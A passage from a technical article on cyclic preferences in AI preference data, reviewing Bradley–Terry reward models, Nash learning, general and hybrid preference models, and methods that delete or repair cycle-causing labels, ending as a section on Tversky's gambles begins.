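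But under the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. The population the labellers come from therefore has no majority cycles, and a reward model could fit it perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, which match the scores in the first worked example, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle 0.8% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never does.

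Impartial culture has a similar problem. In this model, the population is split evenly on every pair, so a panel's majorities are due to chance. Adding labellers doesn't remove the cycles, but it brings the majorities closer to 50%. With 10,000 labellers, nearly all majorities would be under 51%, and a single score loses almost no accuracy on a cycle that weak.

The theorem's other assumptions don't fit real annotation very well either:

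- Every labeller has to rank all n answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few.
- The limits on the weights mean that no answer can be hopeless. A chatbot can produce any number of answers that nobody would ever choose, and adding those doesn't create new cycles.
- Every labeller has a strict ranking with no cycles of their own. Liu and colleagues point out that real people are less rational than this, which they think strengthens the case against reward models. It does if some people have stable circular preferences, but not if they just make mistakes.

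One of their results doesn't depend on small panels. They simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of these produced a cycle. That is a more useful starting estimate than near-certainty, although real populations aren't divided at random.

A cycle among poor answers also does little harm, since a trained chatbot wouldn't give them. It matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that this also becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

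They find it surprising that this holds even when one option is much better than the rest, but small panels explain it too. Suppose one answer has a weight of 9 and its 100 rivals each have a weight of 1. Each labeller prefers the better answer to any given rival 90% of the time. In a panel of three, at least two labellers will prefer the rival 2.8% of the time, so on average 2.8 of the 100 rivals will beat the better answer. With 101 labellers, the better answer would almost certainly beat them all.

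### Finding a mix that no answer beats

Suppose a cycle is real: in a large population, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If two players each name an answer and a randomly chosen person picks the winner, a player who always names A will lose two thirds of the time to an opponent who names C. Always naming B or always naming C has the same problem. Players do better by choosing at random.

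Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities with which a player names each answer. Against an opponent who always names A, the player wins

p(A)/2 + p(B)/3 + 2p(C)/3

of the time, counting identical answers as an even split. The player wants this to be at least 1/2. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the condition reduces to p(C) ≥ p(B). The same calculation for an opponent who always names B gives p(A) ≥ p(C), and for C it gives p(B) ≥ p(A). All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the solution is to give each answer one third of the time.

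If the majorities differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The margins over an even split are 5, 10 and 15 points, so the probabilities are 10/30 for A, 15/30 for B and 5/30 for C. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the same shares would be equal for B and C, because both have the same total of wins.

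This solution is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory and a maximal lottery in voting theory. Because one player's gain is the other's loss in this game, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. The solution doesn't depend on how often labellers compared each pair, provided that the estimated shares are accurate. It also handles near-duplicates well. If the two-thirds cycle gains a copy of C, A and B keep a third each, and C and its copy share the remaining third. Scores based on total wins would put B first in that case.

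A cycle doesn't always lead to a mix. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the solution is to give the fourth answer every time. They prove that when there are no ties, the solution is a single answer if that answer beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), and otherwise it is a mix of at least three answers.

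### Training a chatbot to play the game

Training AI systems this way goes back at least to Christiano's proposal to treat comparisons as a game. He noticed that one system could play both sides. It would produce two answers, and training would make the first more likely to beat the second, which it would treat as fixed. If the comparisons came from a score, this would amount to maximising the score, so he saw the game as a natural generalisation that needed only a small change to existing methods.

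In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a method for language models, Nash learning from human feedback. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which reads both answers together and predicts which one a person would choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, quote the prompt that Munos and colleagues used for summaries, which gives a language model a text and two summaries and asks it to output 1 or 2. The goal is then to find the chatbot π that solves

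max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′),

where π′ is any rival chatbot and P is the share of comparisons that π wins. In practice the objective also penalises both chatbots for drifting too far from the starting model.

Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied a version without these penalties in 2024, and several teams have since proposed ways to train a chatbot against itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe the steps of one such method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO):

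1. The current chatbot writes several answers to each prompt. Huang and colleagues used five.
2. The preference model compares the answers with one another, and each answer's average result estimates its win rate against the current chatbot.
3. Training changes the chatbot so that each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(η × win rate), where η sets the size of the step.
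4. The new chatbot writes fresh answers, and the process repeats. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds.

On the two-thirds cycle, these steps don't settle down. Suppose the chatbot starts by giving A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and η is 6. Following step 3 exactly gives:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 8 | 9% | 71% | 20% |
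| 12 | 66% | 31% | 3% |

C gains first because it beats A, which is common at the start. Once C is common, B gains, and then A. The swings get wider over time. A smaller η slows the movement but doesn't stop it.

Huang and colleagues prove that the average of all the chatbots produced during this kind of training approaches the equilibrium. In the table's example, the average over all the rounds is 30% A, 40% B and 31% C, which is much closer to one third each. A developer who releases only the final chatbot doesn't benefit from this averaging. Three rounds are also too few to show whether a real chatbot would cycle.

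Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that related methods have the same weakness. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a close relative of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its update is the same as in step 3 if the chatbot supplies its own opponents and each round starts from the previous round's chatbot. They show that training can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, the steps are large and most of the answers come from the current chatbot. They find similar behaviour in DPO. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, so developers can manage the problem.

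A fixed penalty for drifting from the original model also helps. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that an algorithm for Nash learning with this penalty converges quickly to its equilibrium if the step size is right. The step size that gives their best guarantee depends on how large the cyclic part of the preferences is, which is hard to calculate when there are many possible answers.

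Koriyama and Liang also show that the choice of method matters little when the cyclic part is small. The first round of Nash learning is then almost the same as RLHF, with each answer's score equal to its average advantage over the original chatbot's answers. The cyclic part has no effect until the second round, and most of its effect is present after that round.

### Representing a cycle with vectors

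A preference model that takes two answers together as input can represent any cycle, but it takes much more compute to run. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions, while scoring them with a reward model takes only 100. The prediction can also depend on which answer comes first, even if the developers shuffle the order during training.

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to avoid both problems. It reads each answer once and gives it a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest case, answer i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ. The log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are then

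s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the order in which the model reads them makes no difference.

We can picture each vector as an arrow on a clock face. For arrows of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120°. Every s is therefore 0.87, so 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% B to C and 70% C to A. Shortening the arrows to length 0.89 gives the two-thirds cycle.

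Bradley–Terry is a special case of this formula. If the first number is the answer's score and the second is always 1, s is the difference between the two answers' scores. For longer vectors, the formula adds up one term for each pair of numbers, and the model can weight the terms differently depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can represent any set of pairwise preferences. Their experiments used two to eight numbers per answer.

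To test whether the model could learn cycles, the researchers built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings of chatbot answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which, for example, A was rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for truthfulness, and C higher than A for helpfulness. They then labelled A as better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each.

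The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no model that scores each option could exceed about 67%. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

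This experiment shows that the vectors can represent cycles, which the mathematics already implied. It isn't evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences, because the researchers created each cycle by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. A labeller who judged every pair by honesty alone, or who added up the four ratings with fixed weights, would never produce a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example that they think is cyclic without any change of criteria, in which three answers describe an arts centre in Mississippi:

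| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

They argue that people would prefer A to B because A is accurate, that some would prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. These preferences rest on different reasons and are held partly by different people. The ratings don't form a cycle, because C has the highest total and beats both alternatives on most of the criteria where they differ. It scores higher than A on two criteria and lower on one, and higher than B on three and lower on one.

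### Adding the score back

Huang and colleagues point out that the General Preference Model cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. With two numbers per answer, each answer is an arrow that beats only the arrows in the half-circle ahead of it. The arrows in a cycle of three spread around the whole circle, so no fourth arrow can beat them all. Four numbers can be enough, but Huang and colleagues prove that however many numbers each answer gets, the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member of some cycles.

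Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ).

This approach gives the model both a score for each answer and a vector part that represents cycles. If three answers in a cycle each have a score of 0 and a fourth has a score of 3, vectors of length 1 can reduce the fourth answer's lead by at most 1. Under the model, at least 88% of people therefore prefer the fourth answer to each of the others.

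Huang and colleagues also tested this on UltraFeedback. They built cycles as Zhang and colleagues had and added a fourth answer rated higher than the other three on every selected criterion. The models first learned that the fourth answer was best, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned which answer was best sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer, and it ended up more accurate. With only two numbers per answer, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

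Both teams also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons, starting from a language model with 2 billion parameters (Gemma-2B) and one with 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B). They tested them on RewardBench, and Huang and colleagues also used its harder successor, RewardBench 2. The table gives percentages, using each method's best vector length:

| Test | Researchers | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
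|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

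The General Preference Model's most impressive result, a gain of 7.4 points with the smaller base model, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model scored almost five points higher than Zhang and colleagues' version. With the larger base model, the General Preference Model did no better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2. The hybrid model came first in every comparison, but only by about one or two points.

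### Whether the gains come from cycles

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict cycles. A model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right, even on RewardBench 2, where most questions involve picking the best of four answers. If the vector models do better, they must be better at recognising good answers, which is useful, but their designers built them to represent cycles.

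Circular preferences in the training data might still matter indirectly, if they distorted the Bradley–Terry scores. But the vector models also differ from Bradley–Terry in having more parameters, adjusting to the prompt, and limiting how large their outputs can get. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to test a model that has the same extra flexibility but still gives each answer a single score, and their tables don't include one.

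Some details suggest that flexibility explains most of the gain. When Huang and colleagues removed design features from the hybrid model one at a time, its average score on RewardBench 2 changed by 0.1 to 1.1 points, sometimes upward. The model's lead over the best alternative was 1.2 points with the smaller base model and 0.9 with the larger, so it isn't much bigger than the effect of an incidental design choice.

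They particularly emphasize the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally correct. With the larger base model, the hybrid scored 74.51% on Ties and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. All the Ties scores they report are multiples of 1/102, so this difference is probably a single question.

The hybrid model's "cyclic" part doesn't seem to be purely cyclic either. The vectors must average zero across all answers to represent only cycles. Huang and colleagues checked one model and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Vectors with that average give some answers a general advantage over the rest, as a score does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may capture some of the ordinary ranking.

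The results from trained chatbots are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with SPPO and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a fixed reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts. After three rounds with the smaller preference models, the chatbot trained on the General Preference Model won 45.6% of the time and the one trained on Bradley–Terry won 42.1%. But the first chatbot's answers were 17% longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. After a standard correction for length, the order reversed, to 36.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.0% for Bradley–Terry. The larger models showed the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may favour more comprehensive answers, but it may just have learned to reward length.

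Huang and colleagues' hybrid model did better on this test. With the smaller preference models, its chatbot won 43.0% after the correction for length, against 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger ones, both won 40.6%.

They improved on this by changing the weights during training. In round t, they multiplied the score part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. They expected a positive λ to help, because the chatbot would learn general quality first and finer preferences later. These are the results after three rounds with the larger preference model:

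| λ | Weight on the cyclic part in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2% |

The best setting ignored the cyclic part in the first round and gave it less than half its normal weight after that. With λ at 2, the cyclic part's weights were negative, so training pushed the chatbot towards the opposite of the cyclic preferences. The chatbot scored less than half a point lower than it did with the cyclic part at its normal weight. Raising λ also strengthens the score part, so this isn't a clean test. But if these chatbots had been benefiting much from cyclic preferences, reversing them should have lowered the results more.

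### Whether an unbeaten mix is a good one

A model could predict every cycle correctly and still leave the developer unsure what the chatbot should say. In the two-thirds cycle, whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative. The guarantee that nothing beats the mix holds only on average over many conversations, because each user receives a single answer.

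This average can still be useful. Suppose the cycle comes from three equal groups with rotating rankings. If the chatbot always gives A, one group always gets its last choice, whereas the mix gives every group its first, second and third choices equally often. Chatbots' answers already vary somewhat at random. But if the developer can find out which group a user belongs to, for example by asking how much detail they want, the chatbot can give everyone their first choice.

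In the two-thirds cycle, tied scores lead to the same mix as Nash learning if the chatbot starts out giving each answer a third of the time. Nash learning has an advantage when the chatbot starts out favouring one answer or when uneven comparisons break the tie.

Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning mainly because they think it preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with 100 labellers, A beats both its rivals by 51 to 49 although 49 people rank it last. Without a penalty for drifting, Nash learning would output A every time, so those 49 people would never get an answer they prefer. The same would happen with a fully optimised reward model that ranked A first.

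Koriyama and Liang raise a related objection, that preparing for the worst possible opponent is too pessimistic because real users don't pick the alternative most likely to beat the chatbot's answer. They propose a method that starts from one answer and repeatedly moves to another at random, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The chatbot then gives each answer as often as this process visits it. For the symmetrical two-thirds cycle, starting from equal probabilities, this also gives each answer a probability of one third, so the choice between the methods matters only for less regular preferences.

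From the start, Christiano thought the game's equilibrium was the only solution that could be sensible if all we have is comparisons, though he said it might not be. He was reassured that no answer in the mix has a reliably better rival. In the two-thirds cycle, for instance, C beats A, but A does better than C against B. He was willing to accept this solution even though it ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

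That standard is reasonable when the comparisons are sound, but it does not correct for flawed ones. If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to every alternative, that answer is the Condorcet winner, and a chatbot trained to equilibrium will give it every time.

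## The view that cycles are mostly labelling errors to find and repair

Before building a model that can represent cycles, a developer might check whether the labels are accurate. Preference data rarely come with correct labels to check against, so most wrong labels look just like right ones. Cycles are an exception because, if the answers have a true ranking, at least one judgement in every cycle must be wrong. The developer can know this without knowing the ranking.

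Suppose a labeller has a consistent ranking of three answers and errs on each pair 10% of the time. When the three judgements form a cycle, exactly one is wrong 90% of the time and two are wrong 10% of the time. Each judgement in the cycle therefore has a 37% chance of being wrong, nearly four times the usual rate, so it makes sense to recheck those labels first. The cycle alone doesn't show which judgements are wrong, but comparing more answers helps.

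### Finding a cycle and breaking it

Suppose a judge compares all ten pairs among five answers, with these results:

- A beats B, C, D and E.
- B beats C and D.
- C beats D and E.
- D beats E.
- E beats B.

We can draw this as a graph with an arrow from each winner to each loser. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to where it started. We can check for one by hand by repeatedly setting aside any answer that has no wins or no losses against the answers that remain. If we can set aside every answer, there is no cycle. Here we set aside A first because it has no losses, but B, C, D and E each have at least one win and one loss against the others in that group, so there is a cycle among them. Software usually looks for "strongly connected components", groups in which the arrows lead from every answer to every other, directly or through other answers.

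The graph contains three cycles: B over C over E over B, B over D over E over B, and B over C over D over E over B. Deleting E over B breaks all three and leaves nine comparisons that are consistent with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. No other single deletion would break all three, because the first two cycles have only that comparison in common.

If the judge errs 10% of the time and all rankings were equally likely beforehand, the judgement that E beats B has a 78% chance of being wrong. The two extra answers make the error much easier to locate. But the complete ranking has only a 49% chance of being right, because other combinations of errors could have produced the same results.

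If the other comparisons are right, a wrong judgement between two answers creates one cycle of three for each answer ranked between them, so mistakes about answers that are far apart cause more cycles. Preferring E to B creates two because C and D rank between them. If the judge's only mistake had been to prefer C to B, there would have been no cycle, just a ranking with two neighbours swapped. Looking for cycles is therefore a better way to find large errors than small ones.

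Finding the fewest comparisons to delete means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest, which gets hard as the number of answers grows. Five answers can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten in about 3.6 million. Researchers therefore use a shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It puts answers without losses at the front of the ranking and answers without wins at the back. When there are none of either, it puts the answer with the most wins minus losses next from the front, then continues with the rest.

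The shortcut doesn't always find the best ranking. In the example, it puts A first, which leaves B and C tied with two wins and one loss each against the remaining answers. Putting B next leads to the single deletion, but putting C next leads to two, one of which removes the correct judgement that B beats C.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use this shortcut while training a chatbot. In their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and a language model compares every pair. The shortcut deletes the judgements that cause cycles, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In the example, the five answers would get rewards of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3. Counting wins without deleting any judgements would tie B with C, and D with E.

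They also define the Cycle Incidence Rate, the share of prompts for which the judge's preferences contain at least one cycle. They measured it on RewardBench 2, with four answers per prompt, using five language models and no people as judges. They report rates of 5–9%, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The share of prompts with a cycle depends heavily on how many answers each prompt has. A judge with a random error rate of 2.4% per comparison would produce a cycle for about 7% of prompts with four answers, but for 58% of prompts with ten. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the prompts have the same number of answers.

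To test TCR, the researchers trained two chatbots with 14 and 8 billion parameters, using a language model (Qwen3-32B) as the judge. GPT-4.1 then assessed the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs:

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench first turn, 14B | MT-Bench first turn, 8B |
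|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 6.58 ± 0.06 |
| Scoring answers one at a time | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.32 ± 0.13 |
| Counting wins | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 6.89 ± 0.16 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |

On Arena-Hard, TCR beat counting wins by 1.3 points for the larger chatbot and 0.6 for the smaller one. With five runs each and this much variation between runs, either difference could be chance. The paper's results for HodgeRank, an older method that deletes nothing, suggest the same. When the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Apart from ties, this is the same information as the number of wins, so HodgeRank and counting wins should train nearly identical chatbots, yet their chatbots scored 52.5 and 51.6.

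However, TCR also beat win counting by 0.8 to 1.7 points under each of four judge prompts, so a small real gain is plausible.

The gains on the first turn of MT-Bench are well outside the error bars, but it isn't clear that they come from removing cycles. When a prompt has no cycle, TCR gives essentially the same rewards as counting wins, so if cycles were as rare in training as on RewardBench 2, the two methods differed on only a small share of prompts. Scoring answers one at a time also did much better than counting wins on this test.

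Liu and colleagues argue that cycles mostly come from random error, and support this with simulations of 8 to 12 answers. About 85% of the judgements that the shortcut deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all judgements. But they gave every simulated set of answers a true ranking, so only errors could cause cycles. The simulations show that the method finds errors under that condition, but do not show whether errors are the main cause of cycles in real data.

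### Filtering training data and combining judges

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that act as judges and are trained on comparisons made by other language models. It looks for strongly connected components in those comparisons and discards the comparisons that cause cycles. Training on the filtered data reduced the judges' intransitivity by 13.8%.

A judge trained on data with fewer cycles would be expected to produce fewer cycles, so the more informative test is what people thought of the discarded comparisons:

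| | Discarded pairs | Kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed with one another | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| The model's label matched the human judgement | 51.2% | 80.6% |

Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so the agreement figures must come from a stricter test. If the annotators could also call a tie, for example, two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time.

People found the discarded pairs harder to judge, which supports Yu and colleagues' explanation that cycles come largely from ambiguous comparisons. But about half of the discarded labels matched the human judgement, so the filter removed good labels about as often as bad ones. Agreement would also be low if annotators had firm but opposing preferences.

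Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, combine the judgements of several judges before deleting any arrows. They weight each arrow by the number of judgements in its favour, then look for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle. An arrow that three judges support is harder to delete than an arrow that only one supports.

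Their judges are also all language models. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, it produced cycles for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the maths problems. These rates are far higher than 5–9%, but much of the difference could come from comparing ten answers instead of four. Some of the cycles may not involve mistakes. If several programs all pass the tests, none of them is better, and a judge that picks winners among them anyway can easily produce a cycle.

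In the main experiment, a language model wrote ten answers per question and the judges picked one. These are the average scores of the chosen answers across five benchmarks:

| Judges | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One large model (Qwen2-72B) | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| Three small models combined | 54.87 | 56.98 |

Three small judges did better than one large judge, and deleting arrows added about two points in both cases. Hu and colleagues don't give error bars. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), gave the last figure as 56.05 and the same values for the other three. The estimated gain for the combined judges rose from 1.2 to 2.1 points between versions, so its size is uncertain by at least a point.

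They also prove that the method recovers the true ranking with high probability if there are enough judges and each is right more often than wrong. For ten answers and judges that err 20% of the time, their formula requires at least 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the ranking. More importantly, the proof assumes that the judges err independently. If the judges all prefer longer answers, combining their judgments strengthens that bias.

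### Repairing labels without looking for cycles

The strongest evidence that bad labels harm reward models comes from a project that doesn't search for cycles. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. They did this in two stages:

1. People and language models labelled about a million pairs. The people had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but made the final decisions themselves. The language models saw similar pairs with human labels as examples. The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model, found where it disagreed with the human labels, and collected more pairs of that kind.
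2. No people labelled the remaining pairs. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, language models decided. A second filter used a reward model trained only on the human labels.

In a test of the first stage, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Giving the annotators guidelines for each pair raised it to 72.1, and also letting them use the tools raised it to 74.2. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the checking, so the first gain may be noise, but the last gain is much too large to be noise. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1.

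Reversing bad labels helped too. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and a version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6. In the TCR experiments, by contrast, reversing a random judgement in each cycle gave a slightly worse result than leaving the cycles alone (51.0 against 51.6). This is to be expected if a typical judgement in a cycle has only about a 37% chance of being wrong, because reversing it will usually make a correct label wrong. The Skywork researchers had other evidence that the labels they reversed were wrong.

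All the Skywork models use Bradley–Terry. Careful labelling raised scores by 3.2 points, compared with the one or two that Huang and colleagues gained by adding a cyclic part to the reward model, although the benchmarks were different. A developer with a limited budget should probably improve the labels first.

The second stage may still have removed real cycles. A reward model that scores each answer has to contradict at least one label in any cycle, so the language models review that label whether it was a mistake or a real preference. The benchmarks wouldn't show this loss if they only test whether a model picks the better answer.

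### Errors without cycles, and cycles without errors

A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers by length, so it never produces a cycle. Even if it is wrong about half the pairs, none of the deletion methods would correct it.

The TCR data suggest that many real errors are consistent in this way. With the researchers' standard prompt, Qwen3-32B picked the right answer in 85.7% of comparisons on RewardBench 2 and produced cycles for 6.7% of prompts. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, it would have produced cycles for about 34% of prompts. So most of its mistakes probably either fit some ranking or involved answers so close in quality that a mistake rarely causes a cycle.

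Choosing a judge by its cycle rate could even backfire. One of the prompts in the same study told Qwen3-32B to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt. Cycles fell to 2.3%, the lowest rate of the four prompts for which the paper lists figures, but accuracy also fell to the lowest level, 76.8%. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether ties count as errors, so part of this drop may come from the judge declining to choose.)

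Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether intransitivity shows which judges are accurate. Six language models compared 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality, and the researchers checked how well each model's rankings matched human ratings. Judges with more intransitive triples tended to match people less well, with a correlation of −0.61, but with only 12 results this could be chance. On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B was intransitive on 27% of triples and GPT-5.4-nano on 11%, yet their rankings matched the human ones about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

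They argue that most inconsistencies involve texts of similar quality, where a wrong judgement hardly affects the final ranking. The best predictor of a judge's accuracy was how often the judge gave the same verdict when a pair of texts was shown in both orders, measured on pairs that people had rated far apart. The correlation was 0.90.

However, none of their judges produced a strict cycle. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. In nearly all the intransitive triples, a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C, which can happen when two small differences add up to a noticeable one. The study therefore gives good reason not to worry much about near-ties, but it can't show whether judges that produce strict cycles are less accurate.

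Deletion can also remove preferences that people really hold. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. To break the cycle while overruling the fewest people, we would delete C over A, the preference with the smallest majority. Nobody made a mistake, but the remaining ranking, A, B, C, is the one the largest group wanted, and it contradicts the 60% who prefer C to A.

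Minority preferences are more likely to be deleted when each pair gets only one label. In the five-answer example, E might be a brief answer and B a detailed one. If most labellers prefer detail but the person who compared E with B prefers brevity, E over B is an accurate label. The method still deletes it because it conflicts with the other nine labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may filter out valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

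### What to check before deleting anything

A developer who finds cycles can narrow down the cause with six checks, starting with the simplest:

1. Look for swapped labels and position effects. Mix in pairs where one answer is obviously better, and see whether the worse one keeps winning in some batches. Reversing every label in a batch turns its ranking upside down without creating a cycle, so this fault may cause cycles only where batches overlap. Then show each pair in both orders. Someone who always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, but not if the last one appears as A–C. If the cycles disappear after these corrections, the cause was the software or the layout.

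2. Show the same pairs to the same person again, after enough time for them to forget their choices. If they have a fixed ranking and err 10% of the time, only about 7% of their cycles will come back in the same direction. Under Bradley–Terry, a particular cycle of three can't appear more than one time in eight on average, because the odds around the circle multiply to 1 and the chance is highest when all three choices are even. A person with any fixed ranking who is right more often than wrong on each pair will produce a given cycle less than half the time. If a cycle keeps coming back more often than that, random slips can't explain it, and deleting one of its judgements would hide a stable pattern.

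3. Split the data by annotator. Each person needs to judge all three pairs, since three labels from three people can't show whether anyone's own preferences are circular. If everyone's preferences are transitive but the majorities form a cycle, it is a Condorcet cycle. The developer then has to decide how to combine the groups' preferences, or train the chatbot to respond differently to each group.

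4. Split the data by criterion, by asking separately which answer is more accurate, which is clearer, and so on. If each criterion gives a consistent ranking but the overall judgements cycle, the labellers are probably weighing the criteria differently from one pair to the next, or choosing whichever answer wins on more of them. Instructions that say which criterion takes priority should remove the cycles, though the developer is then setting the priorities instead of learning them. If the cycles remain within a single criterion, that criterion may still be too vague.

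5. Compare the number of cycles with the error baseline, which is about half the rate at which one person's repeated labels disagree. The developer should count triples here, not prompts. If the count is no higher than the baseline, ordinary error is enough to explain it, and better labels are a better investment than a new kind of model. A higher count means that something else is probably contributing.

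6. Train a general preference model and an equally flexible model that gives each answer one score, then see which better predicts choices that neither has seen. The test should include new judgements of triples that formed cycles before, where scores can match at most two of the three majorities. If the general model does better on those triples in particular, the cycles are regular enough to be worth representing. If it does equally well on transitive triples and no better on cyclic ones, there is no reason to give up scores. If it fits the cycles in its training data but can't predict the new judgements, it has probably memorised labelling errors.

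## Whether individual people hold stable intransitive preferences

If someone makes the same three comparisons many times and their choices keep forming the same cycle, their preferences are probably intransitive. Most research on this uses gambles, because people can compare two gambles in seconds and judge the same pair dozens of times. Psychologists have argued about the results since 1969.

### Tversky's gambles

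Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that people can be consistently and predictably intransitive under the right conditions. The main experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
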